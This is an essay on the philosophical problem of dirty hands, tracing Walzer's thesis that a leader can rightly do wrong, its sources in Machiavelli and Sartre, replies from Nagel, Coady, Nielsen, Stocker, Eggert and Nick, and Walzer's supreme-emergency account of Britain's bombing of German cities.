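# The Problem of Dirty Hands: Doing Wrong in Order to Do Right in Politics

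## What is the problem of dirty hands?

The problem of dirty hands is a question in moral and political philosophy about whether a political leader can be right, after weighing every relevant reason, to do something that is still morally wrong, and be guilty of that wrong. Someone who acts this way has dirty hands. The usual examples are lies, corrupt bargains, torture and killing that a leader resorts to in order to prevent something worse.

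The American political theorist Michael Walzer gave the problem its modern form. His *Political Action* (1973) starts from the conventional wisdom that no one succeeds in politics without getting his hands dirty. Walzer does not insist that this is true without qualification, but he thinks it has an odd implication. If it is sometimes right to try to succeed in politics, then it must sometimes be right to get one's hands dirty. Yet only wrongdoing makes them dirty, so Walzer asks, "how can it be wrong to do what is right?" Many philosophers have replied that it can't be, and that the idea is confused. Walzer returned to the paper in 2023 to answer some of his critics.

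### The dispute over the rules of war

Walzer was responding to a symposium in the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, published in the winter of 1971–72, while the United States was fighting in Vietnam. The symposium was officially about the rules of war, but Walzer thought its real subject was whether a person can ever face a choice between two wrong courses of action.

In *War and Massacre*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel (1972) describes a conflict between utilitarian and absolutist moral reasons. Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences; utilitarians measure consequences by welfare. Absolutism is the view that morality forbids a few acts, such as intentionally killing the innocent, whatever the consequences. Someone who believes he can avert a disaster by torturing a prisoner, or halt a terrorist campaign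 by destroying one village with bombs, may feel the pull of both kinds of reason.

On Nagel's account, absolutists try to do good and prevent harm like anyone else, but they stop when doing so would require a forbidden act. The prohibition must apply only to what a person deliberately does to others, not to everything that happens to them as a result. Otherwise, every option would be forbidden in cases where some innocent people will die whatever one does. Nor may an absolutist commit one murder to prevent several, because his duty is never to murder, not to minimize the number of murders.

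Nagel tentatively suggests that someone might accept such a rule, even when keeping it leads to enormous harm, because we may owe a justification to the victim in particular and not just to the world at large. A rescuer can tell the man he leaves on a sinking ship that he has to save the others, but a torturer can't say anything comparable to the prisoner whose fingernails he is pulling out. Nagel admits that this argument is limited, because a utilitarian would be willing to offer the prisoner such a justification.

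Nagel more firmly rejects the common complaint that absolutists are self-indulgent people who put their own clean hands above the lives of others. He replies that a wish to stay pure cannot be the basic reason against murder, because murder would not stain anyone unless something were already wrong with it. He adds that nobody can justifiably sacrifice his moral integrity for a good end, because if the act were justified, he would keep his integrity by doing it. The second reply is also awkward for Walzer, whose politician is supposed to make the kind of justified sacrifice that Nagel calls incoherent.

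Still, Nagel qualifies his defence of absolutism. He thinks the reasons for breaking a prohibition can become so weighty and certain that holding to it is no longer possible, but that even then the violation "does not become all right." This leads him to what he calls a moral blind alley. A man engaged to two women must wrong at least one of them, but that is his own fault. Nagel worries that the world, or other people's actions, could put a previously innocent person in the same position. That person would face a moral dilemma in the strict sense, a choice in which every option is wrong and morality favours none of them.

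The other two contributors denied that there are such choices. Richard Brandt, a utilitarian who wanted rules of war chosen for their long-run benefits, held (in Walzer's summary) that careful enough calculation will always show either that one course is right or that the choice does not matter. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian at Oxford, argued that people think otherwise because they are brought up with simple principles, which sometimes clash with what more critical moral thinking requires. On Hare's view the critical thinking settles the matter, so there is no real dilemma.

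Walzer deliberately takes an awkward position between these views. He agrees with the utilitarians that an act of government can be exactly the right thing to do, and with Nagel that the same act can leave the person who does it guilty of a moral wrong. He also thinks that a leader who takes the absolutist side and refuses to act may fail in the duties of his office, which make him responsible for outcomes. Walzer still calls this a "dilemma", but it is not one in the strict sense, since one of the options is right.

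### Machiavelli and Sartre

Walzer credits Niccolò Machiavelli, the Florentine official who wrote *The Prince* in 1513, as the first person he knows of to state the problem. Machiavelli advises that a ruler who has to survive among many people who are not good must learn "how not to be good". The ruler should appear virtuous, and practise virtue when doing so does him little harm, but he must be able to do otherwise. Machiavelli's examples of founders of states include Romulus, who murders his brother, and Numa, who lies to the Romans.

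Walzer takes Machiavelli's advice that a ruler must learn how not to be good to mean that cruelty and deceit remain wrong even when they produce good results, though it is easy to read it as the doctrine that the end justifies the means. The wording supports Walzer. If good results made these methods right, a ruler would be learning a harder, less direct way to be good, rather than how not to be good. Machiavelli also keeps calling the methods bad while recommending them, and he judges whether a prince has used cruelty well or badly by its effects. On a rival reading, he simply puts reasons of state above morality. On either reading, the advice is disturbing only if the ordinary standards still hold.

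The name comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's play *Les Mains sales* (*Dirty Hands*), which opened in Paris in April 1948. It is set near the end of the Second World War in Illyria, an imaginary Eastern European country allied with Nazi Germany. Hoederer, a leader of its Communist party, wants to negotiate with the Fascist government and with the liberal and nationalist resistance. He plans to join a coalition after the war but leave the main ministries to the other parties, so that they take the blame for the unpopular measures that will be needed. Louis, a rival leader, considers this treachery and decides to have Hoederer killed. He chooses Hugo, a 23-year-old intellectual from a rich family who is desperate to prove himself, to do it, and Hugo moves in as Hoederer's secretary.

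Hugo wants the party to take power but stay pure, without bargaining with class enemies or deceiving its own members. Hoederer replies that his own hands are dirty up to the elbows, and asks, "Do you think you can govern innocently?" He says lying will end when social classes do, not because Communists refuse to lie. Hugo comes to like him, hesitates for days, and finally shoots him after walking in on him kissing Hugo's wife. When Hugo gets out of prison, he learns that the party has since adopted Hoederer's policy, on orders from Moscow, and now honours Hoederer as a hero. The party could still use Hugo if he would let his reason for the killing be forgotten. He refuses, insists that Hoederer died for his politics, and goes out to meet the party's gunmen.

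Hugo stands for purity, although he accepts assassination while objecting to lies and coalitions. Hoederer stands for accepting dirty hands. Walzer answers no to Hoederer's question. He does not think he could govern innocently, and he doubts that most of us believe even the best of our rulers are innocent. But it bothers him that the question is so broad. Someone who has decided that all governing is guilty has no particular reason to ask how much lying or killing a given aim requires.

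### The ward boss and the bombs

Walzer works the problem out through two invented cases, one about winning power and one about using it.

In the first, a candidate ought to win an election, but to win he must make a deal with a dishonest ward boss, a local party organiser who controls the votes of a city district. In return, the boss wants contracts for building schools over the next four years. The candidate puts off discussing the deal with his aides and refuses even to work out how it would affect the campaign. If he merely feels unclean at the thought, Walzer says, his reluctance isn't very interesting. But he may have reasons. Some of his supporters may back him because they think he would never make such a deal. He may suspect that he is tempted for the sake of his career and not the cause. He may fear that such deals will later keep him from achieving what he is running for. Or he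 may think the deal dishonest, and corrupting to everyone involved.

These scruples show that he is a good man, but Walzer claims that his supporters, if they think the election important enough, should hope he overcomes them. By running, he committed himself to his supporters to do what is necessary to win, within rational limits. Walzer adds that they want him in particular to make the deal because he has scruples about it. The reason is partly practical. A candidate with no scruples would hand over the contracts whether or not the election was worth it, and would do it again next time, whereas one who thinks the deal wrong has a reason to make it only when he must. But Walzer also means that the good candidate is right to think the deal wrong.

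In the second, harsher case, a politician has come to power during a long colonial war by promising peace and independence for the colony. He has always opposed the war and means to keep his promise, though he also saw the advantage in making it. He goes at once to the colonial capital to open talks with the rebels, and finds the city in the grip of a terrorist campaign. He must first decide whether to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings around the city. The bombs will go off within twenty-four hours. The politician orders the torture for the sake of the people who might otherwise die, even though he believes that torture is abominable, "not just sometimes, but always", and said so angrily during his election campaign.

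Walzer allows that the prisoner may have argued against the bombing within the rebel organisation. Whether or not he deserves punishment, he does not deserve torture, so the leader cannot tell himself that the man deserved what was done to him.

Walzer thinks a decent leader in this position should not only feel terrible but also believe that he is guilty, because he is. He compares the leader with a soldier described by St Augustine, who fights in a just war and is sad about the killing. Augustine did not think such killing wrong, so he could expect only sadness from the soldier. The leader, however, has done something he himself believes is wrong, which Walzer calls a moral crime. His willingness to admit his guilt and bear it is the only evidence he can give us that he is good enough for politics but not too good for it. "It is by his dirty hands that we know him," Walzer writes. A politician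 with no morals would have given the same order and pretended that his hands were clean.

Another of Walzer's examples clarifies his distinction between feeling guilty and being guilty. Officers sometimes load a few of a firing squad's rifles with blanks, without telling the men which ones, so that no one need be sure he has killed. If the execution is not wrong, any guilt the men feel is misplaced, and it is kind to trick them out of it. But suppose one of them believes that the victim is innocent and takes part anyway for some overriding reason. If he takes that belief seriously, the blanks cannot comfort him, because his guilt rests on a judgement about what he did, not on an inhibition about pulling triggers.

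The example clarifies Walzer's view more than it supports it. A utilitarian can answer that the leader's judgement is sincere but false, since the torture was the best thing he could do. But the example does show that telling the leader he merely feels bad will not satisfy him. Someone would have to persuade him that he was mistaken about torture.

The two cases also differ greatly in seriousness. C. A. J. Coady, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, points out that a crooked building contract is a much smaller wrong than torture, and that an election is hardly an emergency. In 1973, Walzer thought it was often right for politicians to dirty their hands, but he later limited the idea to threats to the survival of a whole community.

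### Why politics?

Walzer says that people can get dirty hands in private life too, but he thinks politics raises the problem "most dramatically" and gives three reasons.

Politicians claim to act for us and in our name, but they cannot serve us without serving themselves, because success brings them power and glory. Many people want these, so the competition is fierce, and those most willing to lie set its terms. Politicians also rule over us. They tax and forbid, and they take risks on our behalf that may endanger us, with a confidence in their own judgement that would look presumptuous in anyone. And they use or threaten violence against foreigners and their own citizens. Walzer remarks that popular complaint casts politicians as liars rather than murderers, but he suspects that the long record of official killing is behind much of the unease. Nagel similarly notes in *Ruthlessness in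 Public Life* that modern political power has made possible massacres on a far larger scale than the crimes of pirates and bandits.

Leo Zaibert, a philosopher of punishment at Cambridge, is not persuaded by these arguments. In *The Non-Political Foundations of the Problem of Dirty Hands* (2023), he observes that people outside politics also act on others' behalf, and can be vain, overconfident and dangerous. He thinks no one can lead a recognisably human life without dirtying their hands. He rejects Walzer's suggestion that politicians have chosen to face these situations, while the rest of us probably have a right to avoid them. Zaibert argues that if a terrible act is the only way to prevent something worse, a private citizen who declines to get involved may be as open to criticism as a politician.

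His main historical example is Chaim Rumkowski, whom the Nazis put in charge of the Jewish ghetto in Łódź. Rumkowski helped deport some of its people, believing he was saving others. Zaibert doubts that a prisoner in that position was a politician, but concedes that Rumkowski seems to have had all three of Walzer's marks, since he acted in the name of the ghetto's population, was very vain, and was dangerous to the people under him. This seems to support Walzer, because it suggests that the problem becomes acute wherever one person holds that kind of power over others, whether or not he holds a normal office. Zaibert is right that the problem is not confined to politics, but Walzer had already granted that, and his claim about where it is sharpest still stands.

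Giorgini (2023), by contrast, argues in *Machiavellian Variations, or When Moral Convictions and Political Duties Collide* that politicians cannot avoid the problem, because they make the final decisions, and that people who want clean hands should therefore stay out of politics.

### Corruption and realism

In ordinary speech, a politician with dirty hands is simply corrupt. If Walzer's candidate had given out the school contracts in return for money, he would have done wrong with no justification, and there would be no puzzle. Walzer's own phrasing sometimes blurs the difference between corruption and doing wrong in order to do right. Coady notices this in Walzer's remark that it is easy to get one's hands dirty in politics and often right to do so, since the first half could describe any sort of misconduct.

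Much of what people call dirty in politics is only unpleasant. Coady gives the example of a leader who assigns an important ministry to a competent member of a coalition partner, passing over a better-qualified colleague from his own party. The colleague has a right to be disappointed, but the leader has done nothing immoral. Dirty hands require an act that is both wrong and justified, so they are probably much rarer than people assume when they talk about politics.

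Political realism is easily confused with the idea of dirty hands. Realists in the study of international relations have often held that morality has little or no place there. The British historian E. H. Carr wrote that, for realists, "no ethical standards are applicable to relations between states", and the American scholar Hans Morgenthau wanted political standards to take precedence over moral ones within politics. Coady distinguishes two claims that such writers tend to conflate: that morality is relevant to every decision, and that it outweighs all other reasons wherever it is relevant. Realists usually deny the first claim, at least for foreign affairs, while believers in dirty hands accept it. Some believers in dirty hands deny the second claim and say that necessity may occasionally override morality; others think the conflict is within morality itself. Unlike a believer in dirty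 hands, a thoroughgoing realist could order the torture in the colonial capital and feel no remorse afterwards, since he would think he had broken no rule that applied to him.

"Realism" also refers to a milder position in political theory, whose supporters object to "moralism", the habit of judging politics by moral principles worked out beforehand. Some of them, including Mark Philp and Duncan Bell, have treated Walzer as an ally. *Political Realism and Dirty Hands* argues that they are mistaken, and that his thesis is a disguised form of moralism.

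## Can an act be right and wrong at the same time?

Many philosophers think the idea of dirty hands contradicts itself. Coady, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that believers in dirty hands are judging the whole act in its actual circumstances. They think the leader ought to order the torture of this prisoner, with the bombs already in place, and that it is also wrong for him to order it. This is easily confused with two weaker claims that are consistent. One is that ordering the torture is right in one respect, because it may save lives, and wrong in another, because it inflicts agony. The other is that torture is normally wrong but right in this case. If "wrong" means "what he ought not to do, all things considered", the believers' claim is a contradiction, in politics as anywhere else. A defender therefore has to find another sense of "wrong" that is still strong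 enough to make the leader guilty.

### Walzer's replies to the utilitarians

Walzer expected the objection mainly from utilitarians. They think the leader is simply a good man who got a hard decision right, and that perhaps people should honour him for it. Walzer set out three ways of arguing this.

On the first account, a politician should base each choice only on its own circumstances, meaning his options, what he knows and the likely results. He may make serious mistakes, but if he calculates carefully and in good faith, he cannot commit a crime. Someone brought up to think this way would have no inhibitions to overcome. Walzer replies that nobody's moral life is so solitary, because people share rules, come up against them, and have to explain themselves to others when they break them.

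The second account accepts rules, but only as summaries of past calculations that save time in ordinary cases and discourage haste in unusual ones. On this view, breaking a rule after careful thought is no crime, and someone who acts while his colleagues merely worry may even feel proud. Walzer answers that people who break moral rules rarely feel proud, and that they defend themselves as if the rules had an authority independent of their usefulness. He concedes that perhaps rules ought to be mere guidelines, and claims only that in fact they are not. A utilitarian can therefore agree that people treat rules this way and reply that they are mistaken.

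The third account, which Walzer takes from Hare, explains why the mistake is useful. If people broke rules whenever the calculation seemed to favour it, they would often calculate badly. It is better that they overvalue the rules and feel guilty about breaking them, because then they will wait until disaster is close and almost certain. Walzer replies that politicians are unlikely to keep feeling guilty once they hear this explanation, so the theory works best if they don't believe it. If a philosopher tells a leader that he has done nothing wrong but that his guilt serves a purpose, the leader will either reject this account of his guilt or accept it and gradually stop feeling guilty, apart perhaps from some superstitious anxiety.

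Walzer also notices that the third account encourages an innocent man to suffer. In his firing-squad example, it was kind to spare the men guilt they did not deserve. If the utilitarians are right, the leader does not deserve his guilt either, and his friends should try to talk him out of it.

This is the best of the three replies, but it shows only that utilitarians cannot both teach their theory openly and keep the useful guilt. The theory could still be true, and a utilitarian could give up the guilt.

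In a footnote, Walzer considers a fourth possibility, which he finds in the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. On this view, the leader feels guilty because he doesn't know how things will turn out. If the torture achieves nothing, he has committed a crime, but if it saves the city, he was justified and can stop feeling guilty. Walzer grants that a good result would bring relief, but he sees no reason why it should change the leader's view of what he did. Outcomes have many causes, some of them accidental. Walzer writes that "history has no powers of absolution," though the victims might forgive the leader.

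### Justification and excuse

Walzer explains the remaining wrong with a distinction from the philosopher J. L. Austin. Someone who offers an excuse typically admits a fault and asks for less blame, while someone who offers a justification typically denies any fault. Walzer thinks people who break rules for good reasons do both at once. His example is Hamlet, who says while berating his mother, "I must be cruel only to be kind." The first half is an excuse, because Hamlet admits cruelty and suggests that he has no choice. The second half is a justification, because he expects kindness to result, but he does not claim that this stops him from being cruel.

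Coady objects that this tends to collapse the distinction between justification and excuse. A justified act needs no excuse, and people usually look for excuses when they have no justification. Tamar Meisels, who has written on torture and terrorism, avoids the problem by treating dirty hands as an excuse only. Her view is consistent, but Coady thinks it is an unlikely reading of the tradition and makes the idea much less interesting, because there is no paradox in a leader making the wrong decision under terrible pressure.

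The objection seems right about Hamlet's "must". The leader in the colonial capital could have refused to give the order, so he cannot excuse himself by saying he had no choice. Walzer needs a justification that does not remove all of the fault. Hamlet's sentence shows that people talk as if such a justification exists, but not that it does.

### Four ways to leave no wrong behind

Kai Nielsen (2007), in *There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands*, denies that an act can be both right and wrong. He disavows utilitarianism and calls himself a weak consequentialist, but he reaches much the same verdict on the torture. The leader faces two evils and should choose the lesser. Torture would be horribly wrong in normal circumstances, but here it is what he ought to do, without qualification, and nobody does wrong by doing what he ought to do. A decent leader will feel guilty, but he won't be guilty. Nielsen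 calls Walzer's category "a conceptual confusion with unfortunate moral residues". He also resists it for a humane reason, which is that leaders already find it hard to work out which evil is the lesser and to act on that judgment, without philosophers telling them that the right choice was a crime.

Nielsen has difficulty explaining what to say to the prisoner, who, as Walzer describes the case, did not deserve torture. If the leader did him no wrong, something terrible has happened to him, but he seems to have no more complaint against the leader than against an earthquake.

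Unlike Nielsen, absolutists remove the contradiction by denying that the act is right. If torture is forbidden whatever the consequences, a leader who orders it simply does wrong. This works as well logically as Nielsen's answer, but it requires the leader to let the bombs go off.

W. D. Ross, a British philosopher writing in 1930, took a more moderate view. He held that duties such as keeping promises and not harming others are prima facie, meaning that each one counts but a weightier one may override it. A person's actual duty is whatever the balance of these duties requires. Threshold deontology is similar, except that some prohibitions give way only when obeying them would lead to very great harm. Both views allow the torture if enough lives depend on it. But Coady argues that if the balance favours torture, then torture cannot be wrong in those circumstances. He adds that a utilitarian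 could also adopt a threshold, treating a rule as binding until disaster threatens, and would reach the same conclusion.

Coady (2023), in *Notes to The Problem of Dirty Hands*, reports that Ross did allow for "compunction" about the duty one failed to keep, though not shame or repentance, and sometimes for a further duty to make up for it somehow. The American philosopher Robert Nozick likewise suggested that a person who breaks a rule for good reasons may have a duty to make reparations. This comes quite close to Walzer's view. Ross can say that the leader should order the torture, feel uneasy about it and compensate the prisoner, but he won't say that the leader is guilty.

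A fourth approach, which Eggert (2023) calls specificationism in *Dirty Hands Defended*, includes every exception to a right in the definition of that right. On this view, the prisoner never had a right against torture in a case where torture is justified, so the leader infringes no right. Eggert replies that rights defined this way cannot help anyone decide what to do, because we would have to settle whether the torture was justified before we could know whether the prisoner had a right against it. This is a good reply, since people normally appeal to a right as a reason against doing something.

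### What survives an overridden duty

Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, described the thought that even the best available course may involve "doing something wrong". He compared moral claims with beliefs and desires. If two of my beliefs conflict and I discover that one is false, I drop it completely. But if two of my desires conflict and I satisfy one, I may still want the other thing. Williams thought moral claims resemble desires in this way, so a duty can be outweighed and still remain in force. Critics such as Nielsen can accept this as a description of psychology. Desires do persist, but so do mistaken feelings of guilt, and we can't tell from the comparison alone whether the leader's guilt reflects a remaining duty or is mistaken.

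Nagel suggests why the duty might really persist. A choice is rarely just between total outcomes; it is also between "alternative pathways or measures to be taken", and one of these may be to do something terrible to a person. A better outcome is a reason to take that path, but it does not change what the leader does to the prisoner.

Michael Stocker gives the most detailed defence in *Plural and Conflicting Values* (1990). He argues that the torture counts twice. It counts first in the overall assessment, where the leader weighs it against the lives at risk and finds it the lesser evil. It then counts again on its own, against both the act and the person who did it. Stocker calls this "double-counting". The same fact can count twice because it can bear on two questions, what to do and how to judge what was done. Adding the prisoner's pain twice when deciding what to do would still be an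 error.

Stocker thinks this happens throughout ordinary life. Someone who loses a friend by telling him an unwelcome truth may have been right to speak, but he has still lost something, even though he had already taken that loss into account. A case is one of dirty hands when the act involves betraying or violating people. A leader who must torture still ought not to, but he cannot keep that duty, which Stocker calls an "impossible ought."

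The ordinary cases make Stocker's structure believable, but they don't establish guilt. Coady notes that a parent may regret having to punish a child by withdrawing privileges without having done anything immoral. A regretted act is wrong only if it also wrongs someone.

Eggert interprets the doctrine of dirty hands as the claim that a wrong act may be permissible without becoming any less wrong, not that an act is both right and wrong. She uses the case of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. She assumes that diverting it is permissible. But the permission comes only from the number of people saved. The one who dies has not waived his right not to be killed or done anything to lose it, so the bystander permissibly infringes a right that is still intact.

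This answers the charge of contradiction. "Permissible" describes the verdict on what to do, and "wrong" describes what the agent does to the victim, so an act can be both. The remaining wrong is also more than a bad aspect of a good act, because a particular person can complain of it and may be owed something. But Eggert defends less than Walzer claimed, because owing the victim something doesn't make a person guilty. Someone who breaks a neighbour's window to rescue a child from a fire owes the neighbour a window, but nobody thinks him guilty of anything. Torture is far worse than breaking a window, but its gravity alone doesn't show that the torturer is guilty as well as indebted to the victim. Eggert leaves open whether people with dirty hands deserve blame.

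### Necessity from outside morality

One could instead keep morality consistent by saying, as some believers in dirty hands do, that it is always relevant but does not always prevail. The torture would then simply be morally wrong, and the leader would have to order it because of some non-moral necessity.

Coady agrees that this removes the contradiction, but he warns that the result may be "coherent but false". He cites a debate from the diary Hanna Levy-Haas kept in the Belsen concentration camp. A fellow Marxist, Professor K, argued that morality did not apply in the camps because the need to survive had superseded it. She understood the argument but rejected it, because accepting it would have meant betraying her principles to save her life.

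The view that the necessity lies outside morality also fits Walzer's case badly. The leader orders the torture to save people in apartment buildings, which is clearly a moral reason. If the necessity did lie outside morality, it would be hard to explain why he had a duty to give the order, or why his supporters would blame him for refusing.

Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, thought Machiavelli had described two complete moralities, one for private life and one for rulers, and that a person has to choose between them. On this reading, a prince who has chosen the rulers' morality does right by its standards and has nothing to regret. Eggert answers that conflicts would remain, because peace and justice, or freedom and equality, conflict within politics itself. Someone who has really given up private morality also isn't the moral politician Walzer describes.

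### Dirty hands and moral dilemmas

Both critics and defenders often treat dirty hands as a kind of moral dilemma. These cases are moral conflicts in Eggert's sense, since someone has two duties and can't fulfil both. But Coady distinguishes them from strict dilemmas because dirty hands cases always have an answer, which is to do the terrible thing.

The distinction protects Walzer from a well-known argument in logic. The argument starts with a person who ought to do A and ought to do B, but cannot do both. It then adds two principles that many philosophers find obvious. If he ought to do A and ought to do B, then he ought to do both together, and if he ought to do something, he can do it. It follows that he can do both, which contradicts the starting point, so there are no strict dilemmas. Williams avoided this conclusion by rejecting the first principle. Walzer does not have to choose which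 principle to reject, provided that there is only one thing the leader ought to do all things considered. Stocker's version is more vulnerable to the argument, because an "impossible ought" is a duty that the agent can't fulfil. Anyone who accepts it has to give up the second principle, at least for duties that no longer guide the choice.

The table shows how each position judges the torture case.

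| Position | Should the leader order the torture? | Does a wrong remain? | Is he guilty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarians and Nielsen | Yes, as the lesser evil | No | No, though he may feel guilty |
| Absolutists about torture | No | Yes, if he orders it | Yes, if he orders it |
| Ross and threshold deontology | Yes, if enough is at stake | No, though he may owe amends | No |
| Non-moral necessity | Yes, but not for moral reasons | Yes | Yes |
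| Strict moral dilemma | Morality gives no answer | Yes, whatever he does | Yes, whatever he does |
| Walzer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stocker | Yes, as the lesser evil | Yes | Yes, the wrong counts against him |
| Eggert | It may be permissible | Yes, to the prisoner | Left open |

### Does refusing keep the leader's hands clean?

Walzer wrote in 1973 that a leader who takes the absolutist side "remains innocent". He said much the same in an interview fifty years later, when he argued that a politician who refuses to torture lets down the citizens he should protect but has clean hands.

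Christina Nick, a philosopher at the University of Leeds, defines dirty hands as moral conflicts that involve "a serious violation or betrayal of a core moral value". She argues that a leader in such a conflict gets his hands dirty whatever he does. If he refuses to torture, he knowingly leaves people to die when it was his job to protect them. He can think himself clean only by ignoring the value he gave up. Walzer insists that an overridden prohibition still counts against the leader who tortures, and Nick in effect asks why an abandoned duty of protection should not also count against the leader who refuses.

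A defender of Walzer might answer that only the torture violates anyone's rights. A surgeon who refuses to kill a healthy man for his organs does not violate the rights of the five patients those organs would save. Nick replies that rights against interference do not always defeat claims to help. A walker who finds an injured stranger in the countryside may break into a nearby cabin to get food and water for him. But the cabin's owner loses only some supplies, so the example shows that a claim to help can outweigh a minor right, not that the residents have a right to have someone tortured for their sake.

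Nick's conclusion is more persuasive if one starts from Walzer's own premises. Walzer says that the leader ought to order the torture, all things considered, so a leader who refuses has done what he ought not to do. He is innocent of torture, but he has failed the people in the buildings, and he doesn't even have a justification to offer them. It would be odd to call his hands clean, even though they are not dirty in the strict sense, which requires having done the right thing.

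One option can still be worse than the other, so this does not make the case a strict dilemma. But it affects how harshly to judge the leader. Nick tentatively suggests that a leader who could not have avoided getting his hands dirty may deserve less blame for the torture than someone who had an innocent alternative, and that a leader who refuses may have to answer for the deaths he could have prevented.

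## How grave must the emergency be, and who may claim one?

A leader who refuses to do something terrible has failed people only if the danger to them was grave enough to require it. Walzer thought in 1973 that it was often right for politicians to dirty their hands, but he later required the danger to be far graver.

### From "often right" to supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) took up the phrase "supreme emergency", which Winston Churchill had used to describe Britain's position in 1939. For Walzer, a political community faces a supreme emergency when its survival is under imminent threat from an extreme danger, such as enslavement or extermination. Even then, he argues, a government may not attack innocent people while it has other means of fighting and winning.

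Walzer did not mention dirty hands in that book, but he made the connection in *Emergency Ethics*, a lecture he gave at the US Air Force Academy in 1988 and reprinted in 2004. He now held that leaders may not dirty their hands when "anything less than the ongoingness of the community is at stake."

He demanded so much mainly because he distrusted calculation, especially in wartime. There is no agreed scale for how wrong a murder is, so the figures are easy to manipulate. Each side exaggerates its own benefit and ignores the harm to the enemy. It first gives no value to the lives of enemy soldiers, then to those of munitions workers, then to those of anyone who supports the workers. Eventually it counts even the deaths of infants as useful, because those deaths sadden the adults.

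Walzer therefore wants rights to govern ordinary politics and ordinary war, with a "utilitarianism of extremity" applying only when disaster is imminent. He compares a leader who thinks disaster is imminent with a juror in a capital case, who should not convict merely because guilt is 51 per cent likely. The leader should likewise act only when the danger is overwhelming, and everyone else should be suspicious of leaders who are "too easily overwhelmed."

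By this standard, neither 1973 case qualifies. Even several hundred deaths from terrorist bombs would fall well short of it, as Coady points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But Walzer has not applied the standard consistently. Fifty years after the first paper, he still faulted the politician who refuses to torture.

The German sociologist Max Weber, whom Walzer draws on, set no such limit. In 1919, Weber contrasted an ethic of ultimate ends, in which a person does what is right and leaves the results to God, with an ethic of responsibility, in which he must answer for the foreseeable results. Weber thought violence so central to politics that the ethic of ultimate ends was generally unsuitable for politicians. Walzer came to think that firm prohibitions serve politicians well until their community is in mortal danger.

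A government should perhaps face that much danger before it massacres or tortures people, but it would be strange to require it before every wrong. Few people would tell a minister not to lie to save one hostage, even though his country's survival is not at stake. Coady would say that such a lie, though normally wrong, is permissible in the circumstances. If so, the minister has done nothing wrong, and only the gravest acts raise the problem of dirty hands.

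### The bombing of German cities

Walzer tested the idea on Britain's decision to bomb German cities in the Second World War. The raids killed about 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000. In June 1940, British bomber crews had orders to identify their targets and not to bomb indiscriminately. In November, after the German raid on Coventry, their commanders told them simply to aim at the centre of a city. By early 1942, they had orders to aim at built-up areas, not dockyards or aircraft factories. That year Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, recommended working-class housing as the main target and thought bombing could make a third of Germans homeless by 1943.

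Part of the reason was technical. The bombers could operate effectively only at night, and a 1941 study found that only about two-thirds of them attacked their target. Of those, a third dropped their bombs within five miles of it. Crews this inaccurate could not honestly claim to be aiming at a factory and hitting the houses around it by accident.

Churchill publicly presented the raids as repayment for the Blitz. Walzer dismisses reprisal and revenge as justifications, and notes that those with most reason to want revenge were less keen on it. In a 1941 poll, about three-quarters of people in some northern rural areas that had hardly been bombed wanted reprisal raids, compared with 45 per cent in central London.

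Walzer takes the military argument more seriously. From the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942, Hitler's armies were winning everywhere, and bombing was Britain's only way to take the offensive against Germany. Walzer imagines himself in power then, and supposes that without the raids Germany's eventual defeat would have been much less likely. He would have had to bet a definite crime, the killing of innocent people, against an immeasurable evil, a Nazi victory. He thinks that if he had studied the question closely, taken the best advice he could find and looked for alternatives, he would have had to make the bet and accept "the burdens of criminality." He admits that he might have won the bet and still been wrong, because the bombing might have been unnecessary.

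Walzer thinks this justification lapsed in 1942. In July of that year, Churchill said that Britain had planned to win by bombing when it was fighting alone, but that it had other options now that Russia had damaged the German army and American soldiers and weapons were arriving. Walzer thinks Britain should then have attacked only military targets. Churchill wanted the bombing to increase instead, and it continued until the destruction of Dresden in 1945, when the Allies had practically won. Walzer thinks the great majority of the German civilians killed in the raids died after the emergency had passed, and so without any moral reason.

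Arthur Harris, who ran Bomber Command, offered another defence of the later raids, arguing that they would shorten the war and so save more lives than they took. Walzer doubts this, since many experts think that concentrating on targets such as oil refineries might have ended the war sooner. But he rejects the argument even if Harris was right, because it concerned only how soon the Allies would win and with what losses. People have reason to preserve other things besides lives, he argues, including their shared abhorrence of murder. He also condemns the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

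Bellamy, in *Supreme Emergencies and the Protection of Non-combatants in War*, argues that the example does not work even for the early years. He thinks the history is doubtful, and he argues that military necessity cannot require a country to target civilians, because sound strategy directs its forces against the enemy's military. That second claim seems too strong, since one can imagine a war in which targeting civilians was necessary. But the 1941 study supports a narrower doubt. If most crews missed by more than five miles, it is hard to see why anyone was entitled to think that the crews were preventing Britain's defeat.

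Walzer's conditions make it easy to overlook that a leader can be right that his country is about to fall and still have very little reason to think killing civilians will save it. Walzer requires something like a jury's certainty about the danger, but he lets the leader gamble on the remedy and declines to put a number on its chances of success.

The philosopher Igor Primoratz also finds Walzer's standard too vague. He keeps its structure but replaces supreme emergency with "moral disaster," a more specific and much less permissive exception. He concludes that deliberately killing civilians is "almost absolutely wrong."

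### Whose survival counts?

Walzer admits he has trouble explaining why a community may do what a person may not. Someone whose life is in danger may attack his attackers, but not an innocent bystander. Walzer doubts that the number of people involved explains the difference, because then large nations would have more extensive rights than small ones. He settles on the thought that people can live in a world with occasional murders, but a world in which whole peoples are enslaved or massacred is "literally unbearable."

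Coady replies that a single murder can be unbearable too, for the victim's family. A mother trying to keep her children alive in a refugee camp may feel the force of necessity as strongly as any head of government. He also thinks that Walzer conflates the survival of a community's members with the survival of their way of life. The prospect of universal massacre makes any prohibition harder to uphold. Losing a way of life is less terrible, since occupied peoples have often lost freedoms and standing but found ways to cope, and sometimes to flourish. Coady does not think it at all obvious that a government may slaughter innocent people to prevent that loss.

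This affects Walzer's own example. Coady notes that a Nazi victory would probably not have meant genocide for the British. The case for the early bombing is stronger if it rests on the danger to everyone the Nazis threatened, including the peoples they did set out to exterminate. Walzer could accept this, since he quotes Churchill's warning that a German victory would be fatal to the independence of every small country in Europe. But then the survival of Britain's community is no longer what justifies the bombing.

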